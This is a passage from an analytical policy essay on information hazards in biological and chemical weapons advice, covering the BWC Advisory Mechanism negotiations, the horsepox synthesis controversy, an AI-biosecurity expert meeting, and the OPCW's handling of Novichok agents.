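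Rules that protect secrets are a poor fit for information hazards. A manufacturer knows which of its processes are secret, can label them in advance, and will complain if someone reveals them. But nobody owns the judgement that a line of research has become easier to misuse, and the information behind it may all be in public journals, so such rules wouldn't apply. Trade secrets and information hazards also overlap little. For example, a trade secret about packaging vaccines could be worth millions to a competitor but be of no use to someone making a weapon.

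The current draft keeps the older aim. Its text on future investigations of suspected violations calls on states to balance effective verification against the protection of national security information and proprietary rights. The annex on the Advisory Mechanism has no equivalent sentence about misuse. Some of the protocol's procedures could still be useful, since any system for restricting documents needs rules for labelling them and dealing with breaches. The OPCW, which carries out the chemical weapons treaty, has such rules in use, and the BWC negotiators have borrowed from that treaty before. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reports that the chair based his proposal for the Mechanism's reporting powers on those of the chemical treaty's Scientific Advisory Board.

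### What states have said

In the public negotiations, states have argued at length about who may attend the Mechanism's meetings but said very little about what its reports may contain.

Russia has taken the strictest position on attendance. Delegations went through the observer rules line by line in the plenary on 11 February, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, 2026). Russia argued that because the meetings would be closed, written comments were the most it could allow observers. It then asked to delete even the sentence that let a state without an expert in the room send in written views. The United States wanted to keep that sentence, Mexico thought observers should be able to contribute actively, and France wanted them to be able to speak as well as write.

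The same plenary spent a long time on a rule that observers must be citizens of states parties. China supported it as a way to avoid politicising the work, and Russia explicitly linked it to the meetings being closed. Australia pointed out that an observer might be an organisation such as the World Health Organization, which has no citizenship. Canada didn't want the treaty to restrict which staff such an organisation could send. Germany noted that someone with passports from both a member and a non-member would qualify anyway.

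The rule would do very little to protect against misuse. The chair reminded delegations that only eight countries remain outside the treaty. The rule would exclude people who hold only those countries' citizenship and admit citizens of every other country, including any that has a covert weapons programme.

Two remarks that day touched on sensitive information. Austria mentioned that some other international bodies exclude citizens of non-member countries, especially when the information is more sensitive. Canada was happy for experts to join by video as long as the discussions weren't classified, which it didn't expect them to be. Canada therefore seems to see a closed meeting as a private conversation about unclassified material, for which an ordinary video link is good enough. Russia seems to see the fact that a meeting is closed as a reason to limit who takes part and how, but it didn't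 claim that the discussions would contain dangerous information.

Delegations also disagreed about whether experts may raise a subject that no government has asked about. Russia, supported by Iran, Cuba and Nicaragua, proposed that the Mechanism consider scientific issues "upon request of the States Parties". Norway thought experts should be free to examine developments on their own initiative. Austria warned that scientists would miss things if they could look only where governments told them to.

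Russia's wording would make one kind of information hazard less likely, because experts couldn't volunteer a dangerous idea that no government had thought of. But warnings about such ideas are what governments most need from experts, and a published list of requests could draw attention to what governments fear.

Neither that transcript nor the CBW Events daily accounts of the February and August 2026 sessions mention any state proposing a way to grade, redact or withhold hazardous passages in a report, or any state arguing that the Mechanism should publish everything. States may have raised the subject in the closed meetings where small groups did much of the bargaining, or in the papers they submitted. One Russian paper from August 2025 set out principles for the future mechanism. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* lists 128 documents from the talks. None of the 50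 most recent titles refers to sensitive information or restricted reports, but a document could discuss the subject without mentioning it in the title.

Inexperience may be part of the explanation. In CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie writes that perhaps only a handful of the delegates present in February had attended the briefings on science advice before the 2022 review conference. He also saw that delegates differed in how they imagined governments would use the Mechanism's reports. Some wanted "substantive" reports with conclusions and recommendations, while others wanted "factual" summaries of the discussion. The choice affects a report's hazard as well as its usefulness, because a conclusion about which danger matters most carries more of an attention hazard than a neutral summary.

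### What changed in 2026

CBW Events reported that delegations had formally agreed on about half of the draft by the end of the December 2025 session. By the following August they had agreed on more than nine-tenths, counting informal agreement. The secretariat circulated the latest revision, Rev.7, on 27 August 2026. The debates before it show how the provisions on openness were faring.

| Provision in October 2025 | Position in the 2026 debates |
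|---|---|
| Findings "may be posted online" (paragraph 4) | No longer paragraph 4 by August; moved, merged or deleted |
| Closed sessions (rule 8) | Still in the draft in February |
| Limits on observers (rule 3) | Still in the draft in February, with details in dispute |
| Ban on using knowledge against the treaty (rule 7.3(d)) | Uncertain after a renumbering of the rules |
| Assurances of confidentiality (paragraph 29) | Uncertain; related text on conflicts of interest unresolved on 18 August |
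| Consensus reports with minority views | Role of consensus still in dispute in August |
| Annual reports to states | Agreed in August, through the Review Group |

The first entry is based on a change in paragraph numbering. In October 2025, the sentence about online posting came just before the list of the Mechanism's functions in paragraph 5. By the plenary of 18 August 2026, the functions were in paragraph 3, and paragraph 4 covered the experts' geographical and gender balance. The sentence about online posting may have been moved elsewhere in the text or deleted.

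The rules changed in a similar way. The rule on amendments moved from number 10 in October to number 7 in February, while the rules on temporary working groups and observers kept their numbers. The drafters must have cut, merged or moved some of the six rules in between, which included the code of conduct and the rule on confidentiality. Closed meetings evidently survived in some form, since Russia could still refer to the paragraph on them.

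The debate on conflicts of interest is also relevant to confidentiality, because the rules on each depend on experts keeping a promise. In August some delegations worried that declarations of interest would be ineffective without a penalty for false ones, and asked whether the state that nominated the expert should be held responsible. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, commented that experts take them seriously because a false one could damage their reputation and future funding. Concern for reputation would also deter careless leaks, but it would do less to stop an expert who expected to be admired for speaking out.

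A change to the list of functions could make attention hazards worse. In October the Mechanism was to "monitor, assess, and report" on developments. The version the chair read out on 18 August, in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, added "identify" and "prioritize". The Mechanism would then have to rank dangers and could not omit the ranking as a precaution.

Delegates at the same meeting argued over how often the Mechanism should report. The United Kingdom said that holding five annual reports for a review conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. The United States proposed annual reports to the Meeting of States Parties, with support from France and Germany. Russia opposed this because it involved the disputed powers of the Meeting of States Parties, and Iran wanted everything the Reporting Committee wrote to go through the Review Group.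 The next day, a small group led by Pakistan found the compromise, with annual reports going through the Review Group and a compilation going to the review conference.

Annual reporting gets warnings to governments sooner but leaves less time to check each report for hazards. The route a report takes matters at least as much. Under the October draft, the Reporting Committee's report went to the annual meeting alongside the Review Group's. If the committee's findings must now pass through the Review Group first, an expert from every state party could see a passage before anyone had decided whether to publish it. To keep something to itself, the committee would have to leave it out of the text it sent to the Review Group.

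On 18 August delegations also agreed that both bodies would meet in person in Geneva. Meeting in person would make it harder for outsiders to listen in, but Russia proposed the wording as a way to remove duplicate paragraphs.

All of this was still provisional when the last session opened in December 2026. If the Mechanism starts work without a procedure for hazardous passages, its experts could adopt an informal practice, but a binding rule would require amending the regulations. The October draft let either the annual meeting or the review conference do that. By February, delegations disagreed about giving the annual meeting that power. If only review conferences can make amendments, a rule that isn't ready for the next one, in 2027, will have to wait until 2032.

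## What international reports on biological threats have disclosed

International organisations published reports on biological weapons before the BWC existed, so the people drafting rules for the Advisory Mechanism can look at what earlier authors chose to print. They can compare who wrote each document, who could read it, how specific it was, and whether its authors explained what they left out.

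### From estimating attacks to preparing for them

In 1969 UN Secretary-General U Thant released to the public *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use*, which fourteen experts had written at the General Assembly's request. Governments were debating whether to ban these weapons, and for that debate they mainly needed a general picture of what the weapons could do to a population.

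In 1970 the World Health Organization (WHO), which had helped the UN's experts, published its own study, *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Its consultants estimated how many people would die or fall ill if someone attacked a city. They had to assume particular attacks, and they printed their assumptions. This was good scientific practice, since nobody can check a casualty figure without knowing the assumptions behind it. But listing imagined attacks with a casualty figure for each also lets an attacker compare options, which is a strong attention hazard even if the text doesn't explain how to make anything.

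The hazard was probably small in 1970, because the governments most able to use such a comparison had run weapons programmes and had their own test data. But writers on bioterrorism were still quoting the study's figures three decades later, when the people who might misuse them included small groups with no data. A committee that considers only current likely misusers can underestimate the hazard of a report that people will read for decades.

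WHO published its second edition in 2004 as *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons*. The new title reflects a change of purpose, from estimating what the weapons could do to helping health authorities prepare for and respond to an attack. Since the first edition, treaties had banned both kinds of weapon, and the crimes of Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters of 2001 had given health ministries a practical reason to plan. A ministry needs to know how to recognise an unusual outbreak, who is in charge and where to get help. Much of that is the same for a natural epidemic, so the advice depends less on describing any particular attack.

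Writing a report for responders is an easy way to make it less hazardous, and it requires no secrecy. The Advisory Mechanism could do this in only part of its work, because it would also have to report which new developments increase the risk.

### The BWC's own papers

States parties have held expert meetings on science for years, with background papers from the secretariat and working papers from governments. Little of this becomes a shared assessment. In the report of the 2019 expert meeting on science and technology, for example, the agreed part mostly records procedure, and the substance is in a summary of delegations' points for which the chair alone took responsibility.

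A report like this is unlikely to help an attacker, but that is mostly an unintended result of delegations publishing the agenda when they can't agree on what a development means. Governments then get a list of topics that other governments raised, without expert judgement about which ones matter. The Advisory Mechanism is supposed to supply that judgement, so the BWC's past record of harmless reports is weak evidence that future reports would be harmless.

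### How the horsepox work became public

In 2016, the WHO committee that oversees research on the smallpox virus faced a much harder case. The virus officially exists in only two repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee's meeting reports go to the World Health Assembly every year and are available online. The committee's structure is fairly close to that of the BWC's proposed Reporting Committee.

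WHO was already considering the possibility that smallpox could be re-created from synthetic DNA. In April 2015 it convened a scientific working group in Geneva to update an independent advisory group on what synthetic biology meant for the virus. Partly because of synthetic biology, the World Health Assembly asked the smallpox committee in May 2016 to review which research still needed live virus.

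At the committee's meeting in November 2016, one of its members, the University of Alberta virologist David Evans, reported that he had done something very similar. He and his colleagues had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from synthetic DNA. The committee made this public in its report of the meeting, dated 2017, before any journal had accepted the research. According to Axios' *Scientists piece together extinct poxvirus* (2017), the report stated that re-creating viruses this way takes little time, money or skill.

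Achenbach and Sun, in *Scientists synthesize smallpox cousin in ominous breakthrough*, report that the committee also said the authorities who approved the work may not have fully appreciated the need to regulate the steps involved. This remark is nearly ideal for a public report because it told governments about a gap they could close while giving a would-be attacker very little help.

The journal *Science* published the first news story in July 2017, and other outlets followed within a day. By then, two journals had rejected the paper, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*. *PLOS ONE* published it on 19 January 2018. The same achievement therefore reached the public in three forms, each with a different hazard.

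| | Committee report (2017) | News stories (July 2017) | Research paper (January 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Experts advising WHO | Journalists, quoting scientists | The research team |
| Who could read it | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Content | That the work had succeeded, and how easy it was | The same, plus its cost and opinions on who could repeat it | The method |
| Main hazard | Idea and attention | Attention | Data |

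### Criticism of the paper, and the defence

Most of the criticism was about the paper. In Johns Hopkins University's *Scientists bring back extinct horsepox virus in lab, raising important biosecurity questions* (2017), Tom Inglesby, who directs the university's Center for Health Security, distinguished between making the virus and publishing instructions that would make smallpox easier for others to create. He said the Alberta laboratory was one of the world's leading centres for this family of viruses, and asked whether publishing the method would make the work easier for less capable laboratories.

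After publication, Inglesby argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the horsepox synthesis paper removed uncertainty for anyone attempting the same with smallpox, because it explained how the team had dealt with difficulties. He quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the smallpox committee, who said there were "things in this paper that I wouldn't know how to do". Other virologists did not think the work was a major technical advance. Inglesby replied that even if they were right, it was unwise to put the full details in one manuscript. This objection to aggregating the details applies even if every step had already been published.

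Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, answered that many talented scientists around the world don't need a blueprint, because earlier publications already described the relevant knowledge well. They also argued that the work remained difficult because methods sections leave out details that experts know, and because it requires advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people can use. Smallpox DNA is tightly controlled, and possessing the virus is a crime in Canada and some other countries.

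These arguments cover specialists who don't need the paper and outsiders who can't use it. Evans had made the same point to a reporter in 2017, when he was still deciding how much detail to include and said he didn't want to give detailed instructions. But the defence does not really deal with the readers in between, such as trained biologists from neighbouring fields, who could follow a worked example but might not have produced one. Endy's comment suggests that this group includes some very capable scientists, and Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" describes the same readers.

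The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The University of Alberta's *Creation of synthetic horsepox virus could lead to more effective smallpox vaccine* (2018) reported that the virus had protected mice in tests, and Noyce and Evans hoped the techniques would also help scientists engineer viruses that attack cancer. Inglesby thought a better smallpox vaccine would take many years and a lot of money that nobody seemed willing to spend. He added that the team could have studied the virus as a vaccine without publishing how they made it.

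Noyce and Evans might not have needed to synthesize horsepox virus. Evans said there was no other way to get it, but NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety* (2018) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a strain and, as Inglesby noted, would have been willing to share it. Noyce and Evans later added that synthesis provided "commercial freedom to operate". Tonix, which paid for the work, wanted to develop a vaccine. The commercial motive weakens the claim that the public had to accept this particular risk to get the benefit, though it doesn't make the research less valuable.

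Esvelt suggested that the team could have reported how well horsepox worked as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from. He also suggested that other laboratories could have pursued the technique with a virus of similar size that had no especially deadly relative. Both options depended on someone raising the issue early, and researchers who keep their plans secret from competitors don't get that advice.

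### Who could have stopped it

Several bodies reviewed the work, but none was clearly responsible for the information hazard. Noyce and Evans obtained their university's approvals and a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. They also say they had informed WHO of their research interests. Inglesby says that nobody asked the smallpox committee for approval and that it heard about the work only when it was complete. Both accounts could be true, since Noyce and Evans could have told WHO about their interests without mentioning the experiment.

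Biosafety review mostly protects laboratory staff and the surrounding community from accidents. Horsepox posed little danger of that kind. The main risk came from what others might learn from the work, and NTI's *Risky Business* said there was "no clear or routine process" for weighing that risk before publication. US rules on dual-use research would not have provided one, because they did not cover privately funded work in Canada and horsepox was not on their list of agents.

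Critics wrote to PLOS asking it not to publish the paper. PLOS replied that an internal committee had examined it. A news story carried by NEWS.am said the committee unanimously judged that the benefits, including possible improvements in vaccines, outweighed the risks. PLOS did not publish the deliberations, so outsiders couldn't tell what evidence the committee had considered or whether anyone had proposed removing detail. Two other journals had rejected the paper, though their reasons may have had nothing to do with security. Inglesby observed that a paper needs only one willing journal to be published, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

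Scientists remained divided after the paper was published. *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018) introduced two commentaries on whether anyone should have reconstructed the virus. In one, Gregory Koblentz argued that the scientific and commercial justification for the work was weak.

### Was the committee right to report it?

The committee's report is the closest precedent for a BWC science body, but it drew much less criticism than the paper. It contained a statement that the work had succeeded and a judgement about how difficult the work was, and the two should be assessed separately.

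The case for publishing the statement is strong. Governments were debating whether to destroy the last official stocks of smallpox, and they all needed to know that destroying the stocks would not remove the danger for good if someone could rebuild the virus. Specialists already expected the result. Evans told a reporter, "we have been telling WHO that for years now". The committee also could have done little to keep the result secret, because one of its own members was trying to publish it.

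The judgement about difficulty is harder to defend. It carries the authority of a WHO committee and may encourage a reader who had assumed that such work was out of reach. It was also factually questionable, since Noyce and Evans described the work as demanding when they defended their paper the following year. One explanation is that "little skill" meant little beyond what a specialised laboratory already has, but a general reader would not take it that way. It may also matter that Evans had long argued that such synthesis was possible, and by 2018 was answering people who feared he had made it easy.

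A government deciding how strictly to regulate DNA suppliers needs some idea of how difficult the work is. The committee could have met that need more safely by stating who could do the work, for example that a well-equipped specialist laboratory could and an untrained person could not. That would have been more accurate and less likely to encourage amateurs.

The news coverage then added to the hazard, and the committee couldn't control it. Journalists asked prominent scientists what the result meant, and some answered with their own estimates of what kind of laboratory could repeat it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, was more worried about the publicity than the experiment, because it would reach people "who might want to use it for the wrong reasons". Evans conceded to Achenbach and Sun that talking about the work was "to some extent increasing the risk".

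Other scientists thought the publicity was useful. Peter Jahrling, who ran a US government research facility, said Evans had done "a terrific service", because many people had believed it couldn't be done. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US disease-control agency, thought the news showed the need to monitor dual-use experiments more closely. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, warned against overreacting, since creating a pathogen is not the same as making a weapon from it.

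WHO continued to discuss the subject openly. In a 2019 document for its assembly, it stated that synthetic biology had made it possible to create the smallpox virus, and briefly described how accessible the necessary information and procedures were. In its 2021 report, the committee discussed synthesis mainly as a benefit. According to WHO, laboratory workers in one country had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus from its published sequence before that country had reported a case. The committee took this as an example of how the technology can speed up development.

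### The trial run in Trieste

The trial of a BWC science body in 2023 and 2024 is the best available example of what the Advisory Mechanism might publish. At the Trieste meeting, 38 participants from 32 countries spent two days on AI and biology, while 20 invited observers could follow online. The participants heard three briefings and split into two groups to discuss how AI might help or harm security and international cooperation. They endorsed the InterAcademy Partnership's report *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024).

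Although the meeting was invitation-only and held under the Chatham House Rule, the organisers published the discussion at length, along with a list of participants. They named the speakers who gave briefings but did not attribute the later points.

The report contains no data hazards. Most of its statements are too general to help anyone build a weapon, but several pose a mild idea or attention hazard.

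| Published statement, in general terms | Hazard | Value to a government |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces digital designs, and a weapon still requires laboratories, equipment and skilled people | Very low, since the bottleneck is obvious | Corrects exaggerated fears and supports physical controls |
| AI protein design has immediate relevance to the treaty | Attention hazard, because it singles out one field | Shows which experts to consult first |
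| AI might help to give known pathogens one particular new property, which the report names | Idea hazard | Low without an assessment of how realistic this is |
| Older biological threats may be easier to carry out than those involving AI | Attention hazard, directing readers away from AI | Warns against neglecting ordinary preparedness |
| Protein design tools did not yet scale up to whole viruses and microbes | Low when published, but it marks a barrier to watch | Useful only while it is up to date |
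| Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop an AI-designed weapon | None | Helps to keep the threat in proportion |

The comparison between old and new threats is the most interesting of these. It contains no technical information, but a malicious reader could learn from it that the fashionable new methods may be harder than the old ones. The hazard is not serious, because security experts have often made the same point in public, and governments tempted to spend everything on AI need to hear it.

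The statement about design tools was reassuring in 2024, but by August 2026 the chair of the BWC negotiations was citing reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses. Anyone who compares the two statements learns which barrier has weakened, although neither reveals much alone. Readers of an annual report could make this kind of comparison every year by looking for limitations that had disappeared since the previous edition.

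Some of the items are much more speculative. One group raised neurochips, which record signals from nerve cells, as a possible emerging risk because they could generate data for AI. Listing neurochips beside protein design makes the report less useful as a guide to misuse, because it gives readers, including governments, little help in telling serious dangers from remote ones.

### Was the trial report too general to be useful?

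The Trieste report offers governments little advice, and its participants did not try to make recommendations. They singled out protein design but otherwise did little to rank the dangers. They did not estimate when any of the dangers might become practical or compare possible controls. The report describes AI as narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in one list and widening it in another. It explains that the discussion behind the first entry had ignored the cost of adopting the tools.

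The report is more useful for deciding what to do next. Participants proposed a primer for states parties on what AI tools can and can't do, a continuous review of trends, and a temporary working group on protein design and similar developments. A foreign ministry with no specialists could use the report to learn which questions to ask, and could cite its point about the need for laboratories and skilled staff to counter the idea that software alone produces weapons.

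Nothing in the report, such as a mention of removed passages, indicates that it was kept general for safety. The breadth of the topic and the shortness of the meeting are enough to explain its lack of detail. The trial therefore shows that a group of experts can produce a low-hazard report in two days, but it didn't test whether they could safely produce a specific one. The working group they proposed would face that difficulty, because virologists and AI specialists would examine a single danger in depth.

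The drafting process also left little time for a hazard check. A scientific adviser wrote the draft overnight, participants commented on it, and the organisers consolidated the text and sent it round before distributing it more widely. In a second report, on procedure, the InterAcademy Partnership estimated that a standing board would need about a month to produce a report, which would allow more time for such a check.

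In the same procedural report, the organisers called for protocols that balance transparency and confidentiality. This call seems to have been mainly about confidential discussion. They saw the need for a balance because observers, including diplomats and scientists, were present. They did not define the "sensitive information" they wanted to protect, and a rule about confidential discussion would not help an editor decide whether to print a true, unattributed sentence.

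Participants came closer to that problem when they discussed data for AI models. There were arguments for open data, so that others could check whether it was suitable, and for protecting sensitive information. Participants also noted that controlled access to AI tools might look like a limit on international cooperation, which extends the old Article X dispute to AI.

### Reports on AI

Expert reports on AI now also discuss biological threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes biological misuse mostly in terms of what AI models can do and how developers respond. For example, it reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This information helps governments act on the safeguards and the quality of the tests, but does not identify a promising pathogen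 or a difficult step. It still discloses that AI may help, but newspapers had widely reported that idea by 2026.

It is also more open than the Trieste report about the limits of its evidence, including the effects of legal restrictions and classification. Readers can then tell that a short passage on biological weapons doesn't mean the danger is small. The Advisory Mechanism could do the same with almost no downside by stating that it had left out certain kinds of detail, without indicating where.

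The UN also has a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in 2025 with 40 members, and it must publish an annual summary. Its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, which could include misuse by a private individual but would seem to exclude a state's weapons programme. Governments therefore can't rely on the panel to do the BWC body's work.

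## How the chemical weapons treaty's scientists handle sensitive findings

The trial run of a BWC science body lasted two days and involved no dangerous secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has had a permanent science board since the 1990s, and that board has had to advise on a real weapon that some governments did not want to discuss. The convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 states parties. The OPCW implements it from The Hague, with its own inspectors and a network of laboratories.

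### Who commissions the advice and who reads it

*Briefing to States Parties* (Tang and Curty, 2019) described the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board as 25 independent experts who serve at most two consecutive three-year terms and meet once or twice a year. The board reports to the organisation's Director-General, who sends each report, with his own response, to the Executive Council, a smaller group of member governments. He can also ask the board specific questions and set up temporary working groups.

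Under this arrangement, one official sees a report before governments do. In principle, he could ask the board to reconsider a hazardous passage or send it by a more restricted route. The BWC draft does not provide for such an official.

The board normally publishes its reports and those of its working groups on the OPCW's website. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019), a former Director-General encouraged the board to turn its reports into journal articles, because they contained a lot of useful technical material that existed only in OPCW documents. Tang and Curty counted 12 such publications between 2018 and June 2019. They covered subjects that mostly help defenders, such as treating nerve-agent injuries and storing samples. The board asked for more of these articles, and its published discussion of the practice doesn't mention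 checking them for hazardous content.

The board also publishes judgements about how difficult something is. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) considered whether pharmaceutical companies' growing databases of new chemicals made weapons easier to develop. The board thought the databases had not raised the risk in proportion to their size, because most of the data came from test-tube experiments, whose results don't translate directly to people, and turning a toxic compound into a weapon would still take significant effort. Governments can use this judgement to decide how worried to be, while an attacker learns mainly that the work is hard. By contrast, an attacker learns from the WHO committee's remark that re-creating a virus takes little skill.

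### What the confidentiality rules protect

The treaty's confidentiality annex mainly protects information that states and companies hand over in declarations and inspections. The OPCW can also use the annex's procedures to restrict a hazardous document, although they were not written for information hazards.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) restricted its full report on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Britain had asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) reports that the secretariat released a summary on 12 April and presented the classified full report to the Executive Council six days later. The public learned that the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification, but only governments received the details.

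This arrangement left some room for dispute. Britain's representative, Peter Wilson, told reporters that the OPCW had "found what we found, and that is a Novichok", one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. His Russian counterpart, Alexander Shulgin, replied that the report never used that name and did not point to a Russian origin, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Both could be right, because the OPCW had matched the chemical to Britain's description without using the name, and identifying a chemical doesn't establish who made it. But members of the public couldn't check the chemistry, so they had to decide which government to trust.

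The OPCW may also have restricted some of the board's own advice. The most likely example is its 2018 advice on new nerve agents. The board's 2019 report summarises the recommendations and links to many other documents, but it doesn't link to this advice or state whether the OPCW restricted it.

In the OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018), the Director-General asked the board for a list of suspected chemicals, along with what was known about their toxicity, handling, detection and treatment and the availability of materials for making them. There would have been good reason to keep the answers confidential. Even if most of them came from open literature, a single expert document containing them all would be very useful to a weapon maker. This is an unusually clear example of the aggregation problem.

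In 2019 an OPCW staff member proposed a digital archive of technical papers with restricted and unrestricted collections. The board supported the idea but noted that someone still had to define what would go into it.

### Novichok before 2018

The Novichok case offers rare evidence of what official silence about a weapon achieves. Public claims about the agents began in the 1990s with Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists a 1995 essay by him among the early sources. Russia's state news agency, TASS, citing the defence ministry, reports that the 1995 publication gave only the name, and that chemical details appeared in an American reference work in 2007 and in Mirzayanov's memoir in 2008. Moscow has an interest in this chronology, because wider circulation of the details would mean that more countries could have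 made the poison used in Salisbury.

At least one government tried to keep the memoir out of discussions at the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. In April 2009, the US State Department told its delegates to the group's London meeting not to start conversations about the book, according to the leaked cable *Australia Group* (2009). If anyone else raised it, they should "express a lack of familiarity with the issue", suggest that it was "best left to experts in capitals", and report back.

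The cable did not explain why the State Department wanted silence about a memoir that was already public. Yet on a different agenda item, it argued that export controls on certain chemical data were pointless because several public databases already contained the data. The department may have feared confirming the memoir more than it feared the book itself. If American officials had discussed it seriously, other delegations could have concluded that it was accurate.

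In Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, Gregory Koblentz, who studies chemical and biological weapons, gives two reasons why Western governments said little about the agents. They wanted to keep the weapons from spreading, and they worried that adding the agents to the treaty's control list would force them to regulate the ingredients, which could burden the chemical industry and give enemies clues. The article also reports that the United States classified the agents as top secret for years.

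The Scientific Advisory Board discussed Novichoks in 2011 and concluded in its 2012 report that it had too little peer-reviewed information for a technical assessment. In *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, the board's chair, Mogl (2013), went further, saying that the board had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of the agents.

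This was probably an honest description of the open literature. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, found in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) that published accounts contradicted one another and that nobody could verify them independently. The cable contains no evidence that Washington pressured the board, and the board did mention the agents by name in public. Governments with better information kept it to themselves, which left the board with nothing it could use.

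Even so, the wording could mislead. A diplomat who read that experts couldn't comment on whether the agents existed might well have concluded that the agents probably didn't exist. The board could have added, at almost no risk, that some governments might know more, and said whether it had asked them. It didn't make such a request until 2018.

### From Salisbury to the public list

Britain raised the Salisbury poisoning at the OPCW's Executive Council on 13 March 2018, nine days after it happened, and accused Russia, which denied involvement. After the OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, the Director-General sent questions to the Scientific Advisory Board and asked all states parties for relevant information by the end of May. Twelve board members volunteered to work on the answer.

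The board had nearly finished its advice, dated 3 July, when the poison made another person ill. In late June, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle containing it in nearby Amesbury. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Sturgess fell ill within minutes of using the bottle and died nine days later.

The board said it had identified the relevant families of chemicals but found almost no technical data on some of them, especially on their toxicity. It recommended that the OPCW acquire the means to detect the agents in the field, protective training and medical countermeasures for its staff, and reference samples for its laboratories. None of the information needed for this was in the open literature, so the board urged governments to share what they had "in a manner minimising any proliferation risk". It also suggested considering whether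 to add the agents to the treaty's schedules, the public lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection.

Only a state party can propose such a change, and Kelle traces the process. Guatemala raised the possibility in April 2018, and Russia asked for a draft amendment two weeks later. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first formal proposal jointly in October, and Russia followed in November with its own package of five additions. The Council accepted the joint proposal in January 2019, while Russia dissociated itself from the consensus. In February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because the secretariat judged that one of the five additions did not meet the treaty's criteria. Russia and Burundi then objected to the outcomes, which sent both proposals to the full conference of members. In November 2019 the conference adopted both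 the joint proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

Governments that had avoided discussing a book about these agents later agreed to define them in a public treaty document. They limited what a reader could learn from it, probably without intending to. According to SIPRI, the amendment created four new entries, three of which cover whole families of chemicals. A family definition is enough for a government to know what it must declare, but it doesn't show which member works best as a weapon.

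### Did silence limit the spread of knowledge?

In 2018, a decade after the memoir, the board could find no usable data for some of the suspected chemicals, and the published accounts still disagreed. A group that wanted to copy the weapon would have had to work out which account was right, at considerable danger to itself. In a later briefing, POST, the science office of the UK Parliament, still described many details as protected or unknown.

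No one else was publicly known to have used the agents before Salisbury either. HSToday, relaying the American account, calls the attack the first use of Novichoks. The lack of earlier known use is much weaker evidence, because nerve agents are hard and dangerous to make and attackers have easier options. Groups might have ignored Novichoks even if every government had discussed them openly.

Silence also had a narrower effect than "keeping the secret" implies, because the chemical details were already in print and discouraging conversation about them at a diplomatic meeting could not remove them. Officials withheld confirmation of the published claims, along with experimental data that would have made those claims easier to use. In the simple model of expected harm, a misuser was likely to see the claims anyway after 2008, but much less likely to know which of them to believe.

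The 2019 decision ended much of that uncertainty, since the public list shows which agents governments considered dangerous enough to control. If the lack of confirmation was the main barrier, more actors should be interested in the agents now. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* warns that Russia may not be the only interested country. However, a state's interest could also have come from the publicity around Salisbury or from its own earlier research.

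### What did silence cost?

Secrecy could not have kept knowledge of the agents from the state that developed them. If Britain and its allies are right that this state carried out the Salisbury attack, the attacker already knew everything they were declining to discuss, and their secrecy mainly made it harder for other people to recognise the weapon and treat its victims.

The board had warned about this kind of gap in the 2012 report in which it declined to assess Novichoks. Inspectors identify chemicals by comparing samples with a reference database, and the board cautioned that they might miss a chemical that wasn't in it. The OPCW's tests of its laboratories did not cover unlisted or novel agents either. Mogl recommended preparing for a case where there was evidence of an attack but nobody could find a listed chemical, as happened in Salisbury five years later. The board's 2018 recommendations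 on detection, protection, treatment and reference samples in effect listed what the organisation still needed.

Emergency services also had less information. The board records that several governments released information for responders after its July 2018 advice, and it cites British guidance for emergency departments from that month and American guidance from January 2019. Hospitals can use such guidance without knowing how to make the agent. Publishing it years earlier would have added little to the risk of proliferation, though it would have confirmed that governments took the threat seriously.

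Still, the silence may have done only limited harm. Britain, which has an advanced chemical defence laboratory, identified the chemical quickly, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the result within weeks. A country without such a laboratory might have taken much longer to find out what had poisoned its citizens. It is also unclear whether more openness would have saved Dawn Sturgess, who had no way of knowing that a perfume bottle contained a nerve agent.

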